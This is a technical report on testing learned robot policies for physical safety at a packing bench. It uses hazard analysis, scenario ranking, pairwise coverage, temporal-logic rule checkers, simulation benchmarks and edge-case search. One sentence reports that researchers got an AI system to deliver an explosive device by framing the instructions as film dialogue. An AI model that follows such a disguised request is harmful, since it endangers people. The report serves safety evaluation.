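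Nothing in these reports suggests that the robots had learned policies, but the same sequence could occur at the packing bench. Something stops, a person goes in to fix it, and the robot moves again. In a closely similar case in OSHA's manual, a service worker cleaned the reflector of a light-beam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode, and the clean sensor then gave the signal to resume. At the bench, a smear on a wrist camera might stall the robot with scissors in its gripper. When the worker wipes the lens and the image clears, the policy could start moving the robot while the worker's fingers are still beside the blades.

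Older records are useful too. *Fatal Accident Summary Report*, from the US public health agency CDC, describes how a robot pinned a die-cast operator in 1984. His air hose was long enough to clean the floor anywhere inside the robot's area, and colleagues had previously seen him in there while the robot was running. He had recently attended a course that taught him not to enter under those conditions. A retailer should include prohibited shortcuts among its test scenarios, especially when the layout makes them convenient.

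Injury counts indicate which parts of the body are most at risk. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in OSHA's severe injury reports for 2015 to 2022. The 54 accidents with stationary robots caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Accidents with mobile robots mostly caused leg fractures. The retailer's tests should therefore include situations where a worker's fingers are between the gripper and a carton, and where a worker bends down over the bench.

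The accident counts do not give a rate, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent near robots without getting hurt. They also omit near misses. Accident records therefore help identify scenarios to test, but they are a poor basis for estimating how likely those scenarios are.

Hospital records contain many more injuries from household goods. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used them for part of ASIMOV, a set of test questions about physical safety. The records came from a US system that collects injury reports from about 100 hospitals. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, turned 338,265 cases from 2023 into short situations, each with actions that would make the injury more or less likely. One of the original notes describes a 56-year-old who cut a finger while cleaning kitchen tongs.

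The retailer could do the same with injury reports that mention its own products. It could also make questions harder as Sermanet and colleagues do, by adding one fact that reverses the right answer. For example, sliding a carton to the worker is safe unless a jar inside has cracked. Someone who knows the bench should check the results, because a language model can produce situations that could not occur there. People labelled only 163 of the 319 actions in the injury part of the evaluation set, and none in the much larger training part.

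ASIMOV's scenarios are much more useful to the retailer than its scores, because the questions test whether a model recognises a dangerous action, not how steadily an arm would carry scissors. The best score was 84.3% agreement with human judgement, achieved when the model followed a written set of rules.

### What the robot could do wrong

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system, which can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

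The analyst first lists the losses that would be unacceptable to the people involved, such as an injury to anyone at the bench, and then identifies the hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. "A blade moves within reach of a person" is a hazard. "Camera failure" is only a possible cause of one, and "the robot behaves unsafely" is too vague to use. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards.

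The second step is to draw a diagram showing who controls what and which information comes back. At the packing bench, the order system sends instructions to the policy, the policy moves the arms, and the cameras return images. The worker can stop and restart the robot but sees only its movements. The supplier belongs in the diagram too, because it can change the policy.

In the third step, the analyst looks for *unsafe control actions*, meaning commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types and state that no others are possible. With a VLA, these have to be actions that an observer can recognise. For "move the scissors to the carton", the four types might be:

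- **Not provided:** the robot leaves the scissors hanging over the hand-over area, and the worker reaches underneath.
- **Provided:** the robot moves the scissors to the carton while a hand is in the way.
- **Too early, too late or in the wrong order:** the robot sets off before the gripper has closed properly, and the scissors swing round.
- **Stopped too soon or applied too long:** the robot keeps pushing after the scissors touch the padding, and the tips pierce the carton on the worker's side.

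The context matters most for testing because it determines what the tester has to set up. In the second example, the tester needs scissors in the gripper and a hand-shaped object in the way.

The last step is to find causes, which an analyst cannot identify from a learned policy's parameters. The analyst might guess, for example, that the demonstrations contained no hands, but only the supplier's data or a trial can confirm this. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces much of this step with experiments. It divides the task into phases, tests the complete policy in each phase, and systematically disturbs the policy's inputs and movements. The disturbances include blocking up to half of a sensor's field of view and delaying its data by up to five frames.

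Senczyszyn and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated delivery drone trained by reinforcement learning. The method does not depend on how the policy was trained, so the retailer could divide packing into picking, carrying, placing and pushing the carton, and disturb each phase separately. They also feed the results back into training, which only the supplier could do for a purchased robot. They offer no formal guarantee that the method finds every dangerous behaviour. Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) had earlier noted in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* that the effectiveness of the various adaptations of STPA to machine learning was unclear.

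A closer parallel to the bench is MammoBot, a two-armed prototype that supports patients with limited upper-body strength during breast X-rays. In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) combined STPA with a technique that applies five guide words to each step: omission, commission, early, late and value (a wrong amount or wrong data). They found that many hazards came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state rather than from broken parts. They analysed a design and did not count accidents, so the finding shows what can go wrong but not how often. At the packing bench, the equivalent would be a worker who mistakes a waiting robot for one that has been switched off.

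### Known and unknown scenarios

Both methods include only situations that somebody has thought of. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, makes this limit explicit. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which means safety from dangers that arise when nothing is broken, and sorts scenarios into four areas.

| Area | Example at the packing bench | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
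| 1. Known and safe | One jar in good light, with nobody near | Repeat a few trials after every change |
| 2. Known and unsafe | Scissors pass the worker's hand | Find where safe behaviour ends, have the cause fixed or the use restricted, then test again |
| 3. Unknown and unsafe | Nobody can name one yet | Explore with random and targeted tests, and keep watching in service |
| 4. Unknown and safe | An odd arrangement of sponges that the robot would handle well | Nothing specific, because testers cannot tell it from area 3 until they try it |

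Hazard analysis moves scenarios from area 3 to area 2, and a successful remedy moves them on to area 1. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) explains that, under the standard, developers assess known scenarios explicitly but need statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. It also warns that an area's size represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. A supplier that has fixed 90 of 100 known problems may therefore still have the ten most serious ones to fix.

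The standard does not apply to packing robots, but the four areas and the search for triggering conditions transfer well. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) already treats it as a standard for autonomous systems in general. The statistics transfer poorly because carmakers can draw on data from whole fleets that share the same roads, while the retailer has only one bench. The retailer can still use its order history to see how often scissors and jars go out together, and it can count how often the worker reaches into the hand-over area during a week of manual packing.

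*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) criticises the standard for assuming that developers can write sufficiently complete specifications before a vehicle goes into service. It also argues for requiring an acceptably safe response when an unforeseen event suddenly forces the vehicle out of its operating domain. Both points apply at the bench, where a list of test situations written in June may leave out the temporary staff who work there in December. The retailer should therefore keep part of its test budget for situations that are not on the list.

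### A rule for ranking

The retailer now has more scenarios than it can test. It can first set aside those in which a safety function removes the danger whatever the policy does, such as a visitor crossing the marked line. For the rest, a simple rule is to rank by severity, break ties by exposure, and break any remaining ties by how little the existing evidence says. Each factor has three levels:

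- **Severity:** 3 for a permanent injury or a hospital stay, 2 for an injury that needs medical treatment, 1 for first aid at most.
- **Exposure:** 3 if the situation arises daily, 2 if it arises at least monthly, 1 if it is rarer.
- **Evidence gap:** 3 if there is no relevant evidence, 2 if the evidence is indirect, such as trials at the supplier's bench, and 1 if it comes from this bench and this version of the policy.

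All the scores below are illustrative.

| Rank | Scenario | Severity | Exposure | Evidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The worker straightens a carton while the robot carries scissors past | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | The robot has stalled with scissors in its gripper, and resumes when the worker wipes a camera | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | The sleeve slides off the scissors while a hand is in the hand-over area | 3 | 1 | 3 |
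| 4 | Scissors without a sleeve arrive with an ordinary order line | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | Scissors lie tips-up in the carton when the worker reaches in | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Two jars stand so close together that they look like one | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 7 | A cracked jar arrives in the tray | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | A jar has a green label that is new to the policy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | A cleaner holds a spray bottle over the tray, and the robot grips it | 1 | 3 | 3 |
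| 10 | The robot drops a sponge at the worker's feet | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Severity comes first because a single injury at severity 3 would be worse than any from manual packing and would violate the retailer's own safety criterion. The evidence gap comes last because it doesn't affect how dangerous a scenario is, though it shows where the retailer would learn most from another trial.

Many risk assessments multiply such scores instead, which can give strange results. The spray bottle would score 1 × 3 × 3 = 9 and the bare scissors 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, so the retailer would test for bruised fingers before stab wounds. The levels only indicate order, so nothing justifies treating severity 3 as three times as bad as severity 1.

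The rule omits OSHA's third factor, the chance of avoiding the danger. When choosing tests, it is safer to assume the worker will not react in time. The retailer can consider avoidance later, when it chooses safeguards.

Ranking by severity also has a drawback. A retailer that worked strictly down the list could spend its whole testing budget on rare accidents with scissors and never test the robot with the jars it handles all day. The retailer should run a few trials of every scenario on the list, then spend the rest of the budget on the most severe ones.

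### Are the scores too subjective?

Two careful people can give the same scenario different scores. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar criticism of STPA, in which the search for unsafe control actions depends heavily on the analyst's expertise. Scoring scenarios on a finer scale would not help, because a severity score of 7.4 out of 10 would be just as subjective as 3 out of 3.

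The retailer can see how much a disagreement matters by changing one score at a time. If somebody thinks the stalled robot in second place is a rarity and lowers its exposure to 1, it ties with the loose sleeve for second place and the tests hardly change. If somebody argues that the sleeved scissors in first place could cause only a minor cut and lowers the severity to 2, that scenario falls to a tie for fourth place. Arguments about severity are therefore the ones worth settling with evidence.

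*A new integrated hybrid technique for risk assessment in human-robot collaboration* (2026) reports that the German Aerospace Center ran collision tests with a lightweight robot holding sharp tools such as a knife and a screwdriver. Without collision detection, the tools penetrated deep into soft tissue. These results support a 3 for moving blades, at least until someone shows that the cardboard sleeve stays on.

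Team members should write down their scores before they discuss them, so that the most senior person doesn't set everyone else's. If they still disagree about severity, the retailer can use the higher score and record the disagreement in the safety case as a doubt.

Scenarios that nobody listed are a harder problem, because they can't be scored. To estimate how many are missing, two teams can list scenarios separately and compare the results. Suppose each team finds 20 scenarios and 10 appear on both lists. Team B found half of team A's scenarios, which suggests that it found about half of all scenarios. The total would then be about 40, of which the teams have found 30. The real number is probably higher, because people with similar experience tend to overlook the same things. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers another check, a fixed structure for writing scenarios that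 makes gaps easier to see.

### Covering combinations

Some dangers appear only when two ordinary circumstances coincide, such as dim light and a smeared camera. A ranked list easily misses these dangers because neither circumstance looks alarming alone. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten factors with two values each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. *Pairwise coverage* requires only that every pair of values from two different factors occur together in at least one scenario. Ten factors form 45 pairs, each with four combinations of values, and six well-chosen scenarios can cover all 180 combinations.

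In the table below, 0 stands for the first value of each factor and 1 for the second.

| Factor (0 / 1) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 500 / 300 lux | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand-over area: empty / hand inside | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Item carried: jar / scissors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tray: neat / jumbled | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Item's position: centre / edge of tray | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
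| Carton: large / small | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Padding: flat / bunched up | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrist camera: clean / smeared | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Order: two / four items | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Start: fresh / after a stall | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every factor is 0 in scenario A, so that scenario covers the case where both factors are 0 for all 45 pairs. Each factor is then 1 in exactly three of the other five scenarios, and no two factors use the same three. Any two different groups of three chosen from five share at least one scenario, where both factors are 1. Each group also contains a scenario that the other lacks, where one factor is 1 and the other is 0. All four combinations therefore occur for every pair. There are exactly ten ways to choose three scenarios from five, which is enough to give each of the ten factors a different group.

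If scenario C fails, the tester doesn't yet know which pair is responsible. The tester can narrow it down by resetting one factor at a time to 0 and repeating the trial. Because the policy can behave differently in the same set-up, each version needs several runs.

Six scenarios can cover at most 720 of the 960 possible combinations of three factor values. The table misses, for example, the combination of scissors in the gripper, a hand in the area and a start after a stall, which is the second-ranked scenario on the retailer's list. Pairwise tests can therefore supplement the ranked list but cannot replace it.

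The six scenarios also do not show how often the robot will fail. The table gives ordinary and extraordinary situations equal weight, so two failures in six scenarios would not mean a failure rate of one in three in service. Suppose every factor takes the value 0 nine times out of ten, independently of the others. Scenario A would then make up 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of all work at the bench. Each of the other five scenarios has six factors at 1 and four at 0, so it would occur less than once in a million runs. A failure in one of them is still useful, because the pair of values that caused it may be much more common than the whole scenario.

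*Situation coverage* measures how much of the robot's surroundings the tests have included. Counting the lines of code that tests have run, as software engineers often do, means little for a neural network, because it uses the same code for every image. The retailer can instead divide the work at the bench into types of situation. Combining four phases (picking, carrying, placing and pushing the carton), three kinds of load (jars, scissors and other goods) and three positions of the worker (out of reach, hand in the hand-over area, leaning over the bench) gives 36 types. If the trials have included 27 of them, situation coverage is 75%.

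That percentage depends on how finely the retailer divides the work. If the retailer also distinguishes three levels of light, the 36 types become 108, and 27 trials that each covered a different type now cover 25% instead of 75%. A supplier that quotes a high figure should therefore provide the grid as well. The empty cells are more informative than the percentage, because nine untested types that involve scissors near a hand are far worse than nine that involve sponges.

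Published guidance does not settle how fine the grid should be. Hodge and colleagues note that SACE, the York guidance for whole systems, encourages scenario coverage in simulation but gives little advice on how to achieve it. A workable approach is to start with the factors in the ranked list and split a cell whenever two trials within it give clearly different results. For example, if the robot carries scissors steadily past a bare hand but not a gloved one, "hand in the hand-over area" has to be split into bare hands and gloved hands.

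## What should count as a failure in a test?

In the first scenario on the retailer's list, the worker straightens a carton while the robot carries scissors past. If the robot packs the right goods but swings the blades within five centimetres of the worker's hand, a test that checks only the finished carton records a success. If the robot instead stops above the tray and waits, the same test records a failure, although nobody was in danger. Each trial therefore needs two results, one for the task and one for safety.

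| | No safety rule broken | Safety rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| **Order packed** | The scissors reach the carton well away from the hand | The blades pass close to the hand on the way |
| **Order not packed** | The robot stops and waits | The robot drops a jar beside the worker |

*ManiGuard* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores simulated household tasks in this way. It runs 200 base tasks in five conditions: the original, and versions that change the target object's colour, the wording of the instruction, the objects' positions or the room. Each is repeated three times, giving 3,000 trials per policy. For four VLAs given further training on these tasks, between 6% and 21% of successful trials in the original condition broke a safety rule.

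A low violation rate can mislead too. VLAs without the extra training broke no rule in 78% to 83% of trials, but they completed fewer than 2% of the tasks. In at least half of the trials without a violation, the arm never touched an object that mattered to the task.

Telling a robot to be careful can have a similar effect. In an exploratory test, *SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) added a long list of precautions to the instructions for one vision-language-action (VLA) model. The share of trials with a violation fell from 71.8% to 65.1%, but task success fell from 43.9% to 6.9%. A supplier could present this as a safety improvement by quoting only the violation rates.

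### Rules that a computer can check

A computer can check a safety rule over a whole trial if the rule uses facts that are either true or false at each moment, such as "a hand is in the hand-over area". Temporal logic describes how such facts may follow one another. In the table below, G means "at every moment of the trial", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and W means "until".

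| Rule in words | Rule in temporal logic | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| While the robot carries scissors, the tips **always** point away from the worker. | G(carries scissors → tips point away) | The robot lifts scissors |
| The robot **never** moves scissors in the hand-over area while a hand is there. | G((holds scissors ∧ hand in area) → ¬scissors move in area) | A hand is in the area while the robot holds scissors |
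| Once the robot lifts a jar, it keeps a firm grip **until** the bench or carton supports the jar. | G(jar lifted → (firm grip W jar supported)) | The robot lifts a jar |

Standard software can turn each formula into a small checking program. For the jar rule, the program waits until the robot lifts a jar and then checks the grip. If something supports the jar, the program returns to waiting. If the grip fails first, it records a violation. Peng and colleagues' checker keeps that verdict for the rest of the trial. Huang and colleagues reset theirs once the robot recovers, so they can also count repeated violations and measure how long each one lasts.

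The W stands for a "weak" until. A strict until would require the robot to put the jar down eventually, so a trial that ended with the jar still safely in the gripper would count as a violation. Rules that require something to happen "eventually" can fail only when the recording ends, so Huang and colleagues set a deadline. For example, an object must come to rest within five seconds of leaving the gripper.

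They also found that a simple grip rule can miss a dropped object, because the checker may classify the fall as a deliberate release. They added a second rule that checks for signs that the release was intended, such as an opening gripper. Filtering out sensor noise can also hide a drop. A jar that falls 20 centimetres is in the air for about 0.2 seconds, so a checker that ignores changes shorter than 0.25 seconds would miss the drop.

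The retailer should not copy time limits from a benchmark without checking them. Huang and colleagues tolerate unwanted contact for up to one second so that brief grazes in a simulated kitchen don't count, but a blade can cut a hand in far less time. The "never" rule also needs some tolerance, because a hand may enter while the scissors are already moving and no arm stops instantly. But a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second, the fastest in the retailer's scenario, travels 32 centimetres in just 0.2 seconds.

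### Rules that were never triggered

In logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. A trial in which the robot packs only sponges therefore satisfies both scissors rules, and 500 such trials would all pass without testing either rule. The checker needs a third verdict, "not triggered", alongside "passed" and "violated".

Huang and colleagues divide the number of violations by the number of times a rule was triggered. Suppose the retailer runs 200 trials, a hand meets the scissors in 20 of them, and the robot breaks the "never" rule in three of those 20. The violation rate is 1.5% per trial but 15% per trigger. If no trial triggers a rule, the claim that depends on it still has no support, and its diamond stays in the safety-case diagram.

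Peng and colleagues check only whether the arm touched an object relevant to the task. A robot that nudges a jar and then stalls would pass this check without triggering the grip rule. Rates per trigger also have a weakness. A clumsy robot that grasps the same jar five times triggers the rule five times, so four good grasps make one bad grasp count for less in the rate.

The retailer should report both rates, since they can move in opposite directions. Training on Peng and colleagues' tasks raised the share of trials in which π0 touched a relevant object from 56% to 96%. The share of those trials with a violation fell from 30% to 25%. Multiplying the two shares gives the violation rate over all trials, which rose from about 17% to 24%. The policy was safer when it acted, but it acted so much more often that a person beside it would have faced more violations per shift.

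### How far success and safety diverge

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies and three differently trained versions of one of them, with 50 trials per task. They used 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365 and 40 simpler tabletop tasks from LIBERO, both simulated test suites. They did not test every policy in both.

On the tabletop tasks, more successful policies were also safer, with a correlation of −0.99 between success and violations per trigger. On the kitchen tasks the correlation was +0.66, which would mean that more successful policies were less safe, but it is based on only five policies and is not statistically significant. The three training versions of one policy are better evidence. Their success ranged from 17.8% to 54.7% while violations stayed at about 5 per 100 triggers, so more training made the policy much better at its tasks without making it safer per trigger.

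The share of kitchen trials with at least one violation rose from 12% for single-step tasks to 60% for the longest tasks. Failed trials had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per trigger as successful ones, so a retailer that reviewed only completed orders would miss many of the most dangerous trials.

Unwanted contact was the most common violation in the kitchen, partly because it had more opportunities to occur. Contact triggered a rule 8 to 19 times per trial, compared with about twice for releasing an object. Per trigger, releases and actions that started in unsafe conditions were roughly as risky as contact. Among the policies, OpenVLA had the most trouble with collisions, while π0 and π0.5 more often failed to get objects into the intended container.

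Peng and colleagues' results show how much depends on the task. These are the figures for π0.5, their safest policy once it had touched something, in the original condition:

| Task | Safety rule | Trials with a violation, among those in which the arm touched a relevant object |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch an object from clutter | Drop, topple or spill nothing | 0% |
| Cover a container, then move it | Keep it on the table until the lid is on, and don't drop it | 3% |
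| Put an object in a drawer | Drop or topple nothing | 30% |
| Take an object from a stack | Drop or topple nothing | 30% |
| Close a jar, then move it | Keep it on the table until it is closed, and don't drop or tip it | 39% |
| Wipe a container, then pour food in | Never touch or drop the food | 45% |

A single average would hide these differences and can also hide changes over time. Grip violations fell from 4.4 to 2.5 per 100 triggers between the least and most successful of Huang and colleagues' three training versions, while violations of the rule about getting things into the right container rose from 3.8 to 8.2. The retailer should therefore ask for results for each rule and for when each violation happened. In Peng and colleagues' trials, the weakest policies usually broke a rule almost as soon as they touched something, whereas the stronger ones did so partway through the movement.

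### When the same movement becomes dangerous

A robot can move well and still fail, because a movement that is safe with one object may be dangerous with another. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of scenarios that need the same movements but involve different objects. In one pair, the robot places a power bank on a tray in one scenario and on a cooktop in the other. Unlike ASIMOV's written questions, these trials test what the robot does.

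Chen and colleagues trained four VLAs only on the safe versions. As the policies improved at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the dangerous ones. The researchers then tested π0 on a real arm, using harmless stand-ins such as a soft mannequin for a baby. It completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. For handing something to the baby, the rates were 89% and 82%.

The safe version in each pair shows whether the robot can make the movement at all. The retailer's paired trials with sleeved and unsleeved scissors also show this, if the scissors start from the same position each time.

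After Chen and colleagues added refusal examples to the training data, π0 completed only 0.4% of the dangerous tasks on the real arm and still completed 47.4% of the safe ones. This is a large improvement, but the refusal examples came from the same kinds of scenario as the tests. In simulation, the remaining failures were concentrated in easily confused pairs. The two instructions in each pair also differed, which gave the policy a clue that the packing robot would not have, because its order lines are identical.

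*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, 2026) argues that robots need safeguards that take context into account. A chatbot can treat any request for bomb-making instructions as dangerous, but pouring hot water, Pappas's example, is dangerous only in some situations. According to Penn Engineering, the paper also cites a case in which researchers persuaded an AI system to deliver an explosive device by disguising the instructions as film dialogue.

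If context matters, the safety rules used in tests must refer to the objects and people present as well as speeds and distances. Huang and colleagues write rules about properties such as "fragile", so that one rule covers every fragile object. The retailer could label its 40 products "sharp", "fragile" or "heavy" in the same way, and a new product would then inherit the right rules. But these labels don't describe an object's condition. A cracked jar has the same product number as a sound one, so the tester has to record the condition of the goods in each trial. The tester also still needs the hazard analysis to decide which contexts to include.

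### Who judges the trial

In a simulator, the checking program can read every position and contact exactly. Huang and colleagues tested their checker on recordings of people steering the robots. A reviewer examined all 81 violations it reported, plus 19 passes, and agreed with every verdict. This is good evidence that the checker raises few false alarms on such recordings, but 19 passes are too few to show how many violations it misses. The results also may not carry over to the policies' own trials, which are clumsier than the human ones.

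A real bench doesn't provide such exact information, so the retailer could put tracking markers on the scissors and a dummy hand, and a force sensor inside the hand. These instruments should be separate from the robot's own cameras, because a smeared lens could otherwise cause errors in both the policy and the judge.

People can judge things that sensors can't measure, but they make mistakes too. In Peng and colleagues' trials on a real arm, the robot's operator scored the results. Someone who has to watch the robot and be ready to stop it can easily miss a brief slip. It is better to have two people score the video separately, without knowing which version of the policy they are watching. If they often disagree, the rule for what counts as a failure is probably too vague.

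A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, could review far more video. Chen and colleagues used one to block dangerous actions before the robot carried them out. It recognised every electrical and fire hazard, 93% of the hazards to people and none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away valuables. In the category of hazards to people, it also raised false alarms in 22% of the safe scenarios.

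Suppose a model with the same error rates reviewed 300 trials, six of which were dangerous (illustrative numbers). It would flag about 71 trials, including five or six of the dangerous ones. Staff would have far less video to watch, but if the model's errors were independent, it would have a 35% chance of missing at least one dangerous trial (1 − 0.93⁶). People should therefore watch every trial for scenarios with the highest severity score.

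The retailer can measure any judge's error rate by staging violations. An operator steers the arm remotely and moves blunt scissors past the dummy hand in some recordings but not others. The retailer then counts how many staged violations the judge misses.

### Grading near misses

A robot may fail to cause harm only because it is clumsy. Chen and colleagues therefore record three stages: the gripper comes within 10 centimetres of the relevant object, the robot reaches a position from which the dangerous result is imminent, and the result occurs. In simulation, the model π0 completed 33% of the dangerous tasks but reached the second stage in 61%. In a task that involved pushing an object into a power socket, NORA would have looked slightly safer than VLA-Adapter if only completed harm were counted (34% of trials against 36%), but it reached the second stage much more often (62% against 46%).

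At the packing bench, distance is an incomplete measure of a near miss. A blade 12 centimetres from a hand and closing at 1.2 metres per second would reach it in 0.1 seconds. At 0.1 metres per second, it would take 1.2 seconds. The retailer could use both the rules and this time to contact to grade its trials (the half-second limit is illustrative):

| Grade | What happened | What the retailer does |
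|---|---|---|
| 0 | The robot kept every triggered rule, with time to spare | Records a pass |
| 1 | The robot kept the rules, but a blade came within half a second of the hand | Records a pass and repeats the trial with small changes |
| 2 | The robot broke a rule without touching the hand | Records a safety failure |
| 3 | A blade touched the dummy hand | Records a safety failure and suspends trials with scissors |

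If the tester presses the emergency stop to protect the dummy hand, the trial should receive at least grade 2. Discarding such trials as incomplete would remove the ones that matter most.

### From simulated violations to physical harm

Peng and colleagues repeated two of their tasks on a real arm, with 30 trials for each combination of policy, task and condition. Simulation ranked the three policies correctly by how often they completed the task safely. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.88 for the safe completion rate but only 0.09 for the violation rate.

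In the clutter task, with the target object recoloured or the objects moved, the policies broke no rule in 90 simulated trials but broke a rule in 53 of 90 real trials. The difference went the other way for one policy in the drawer task. With the same kinds of change, it broke a rule in nine of 30 simulated trials and four of 30 real ones. Scoring may explain some of the difference, since a program judged the simulated trials and a person judged the real ones.

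The definition of each failure also matters. In the simulator, an object counts as "dropped" only when it has fallen almost to the floor. A jar that fell onto the bench, cracked and stayed upright would break no rule. *OopsieVerse* (2026) comes closer to measuring real consequences by converting simulated contact forces, temperature changes and spilled liquids into amounts of damage, so a hard knock counts for more than a light touch. But it measures damage to the robot and its surroundings, and a scratch on a carton is a poor guide to how deeply a blade would cut a hand.

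If a scenario causes a violation in simulation, the retailer can repeat that scenario at the bench with a dummy hand. The retailer should not use the simulated violation rate to estimate how often the worker would get hurt.

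## How can edge cases be found when no program fixes the behaviour?

The retailer's ranked list and pairwise table contain only situations and factors that somebody thought of. People tend to imagine what would confuse a person, such as dim light or clutter, but a neural network may fail because of a label that no packer would notice. Nobody can find such weaknesses by inspecting the learned policy, so the retailer also needs ways to search for them.

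### Why guessing is not enough

Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* explains why collecting more data has not solved this problem for self-driving cars. Each possible surprise is so rare that it is probably missing from the training data, but there are so many that together they are too common to ignore. Koopman compares the data to a million lottery tickets, a large sample that probably doesn't include a grand prize.

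Suppose a packing robot could meet 10,000 kinds of surprise, each of which occurs once in a million orders. Together they would affect one order in 100. A test with 500 orders would reveal about five surprises, almost certainly all of different kinds. If the supplier then fixed all five, the other 9,995 kinds would still affect 0.9995% of orders.

Some surprises lie far outside the training data, such as a frozen road for a car that has learned only from dry and wet ones. Others lie in a gap between familiar conditions, such as a road still damp after rain. At the packing bench, the demonstrations might include scissors with a sleeve and scissors without one, but none with the sleeve halfway off.

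The surprises that are hardest to guess involve only ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole stands in the ground, a car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. At the packing bench, gloves, jars and crumpled padding are equally ordinary, but a glove lying on the padding might look like a hand or something to pack.

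Koopman counts anything under-represented in the training data as an edge case, even if people see it every day. A user who can't inspect that data won't find all such cases by listing what is rare at its own site. Far fewer kinds of rare situation arise at a packing bench than on a city street, though, because the retailer controls the goods, the lighting and who comes near.

Automated search can replace some guesswork. The methods below run a system many times in a simulator, so they suit suppliers and integrators better than the retailer. But the retailer can ask for the results and use several of the ideas at its own bench.

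### Sampling broadly, then near the boundary

A simple search spreads trials over the whole range of conditions and then adds more where success turns into failure. *ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) did this with simulated robots that pick up an object and put it down. The first stage had 20,000 runs, half with a two-fingered gripper and half with a suction gripper. It varied up to eight factors, including the object's mass, size and friction, the number of obstacles and the error in the arm's joint positions.

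For the two-fingered gripper, Kim then divided the range of each continuous factor into ten bins and kept the bins with a success rate between 30% and 70%. The second stage added 10,000 runs in those bins. All 30,000 runs took less than 14 hours on one workstation. A scripted controller moved the arms throughout, so the results illustrate how the search works but don't show where a learned policy would fail.

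From the 20,000 runs with the two-fingered gripper, Kim derived a formula for the friction at which the robot succeeds half the time with an object of *m* kilograms:

μ\*(m) = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

Here μ is the coefficient of friction, the sideways force needed to make two surfaces slide divided by the force pressing them together. For 0.5 kilograms, the formula gives 1.6785 / 2.991, or 0.56.

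| Mass of object | Friction needed for 50% success |
|---|---|
| 0.1 kg | 0.43 |
| 0.5 kg | 0.56 |
| 1.0 kg | 0.82 |
| 1.4 kg | 1.19 |

The highest friction in the runs was 1.2, so the formula predicts that most attempts with anything heavier than about 1.4 kilograms will fail at every friction Kim tried. The retailer's list includes products of up to 2 kilograms.

Kim's text gives a friction of 0.62 for a 1-kilogram object, but the formula gives 0.82. At 0.62, the model predicts success in only 39% of attempts. Kim also recommends two operating limits, a friction above 0.49 and a mass below 0.94 kilograms. An object of 0.9 kilograms with a friction of 0.5 meets both, but the model predicts a 35% chance of success, because weight and slipperiness each worsen the other's effect. A buyer who receives limits of this kind should ask for results from cases where several factors are close to their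 limits at once.

A 50% boundary is far too low for a safety case, and it marks where the task fails rather than where someone could get hurt. The most common failure was running out of time at low friction and a collision at the highest friction. The retailer would want to run the same search with "no safety rule broken" as the success criterion instead of "object delivered".

This kind of search needs a simulator that can run the policy thousands of times, but no access to the network's parameters. It can miss a small cluster of failures inside a bin with a good average result, and it can't reveal the effect of a factor that nobody varied, such as the colour of a label. Some cases are physically impossible. Because Kim varied mass and size independently, a cube 2 centimetres wide could weigh 2 kilograms, making it more than ten times as dense as gold.

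A search can also adjust after every trial instead of once. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, begin by choosing scenes that differ as much as possible from those already tested. Once they have seen both successes and failures, they train a small model to predict which scenes will fail. In one version of the method, each candidate scene gets this score:

score = α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from the nearest tested scene

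The distance runs from 0 to 1, and the weight α on predicted failure rises during the search to at most 0.85. Suppose scene A has a predicted failure chance of 0.9 but is close to an earlier test (distance 0.1), while scene B has a predicted failure chance of 0.3 and a distance of 0.8. Early on, when α is 0.2, B scores 0.70 and A scores 0.26. When α reaches 0.85, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.38. The search therefore shifts from scenes unlike earlier tests towards scenes predicted to cause a failure.

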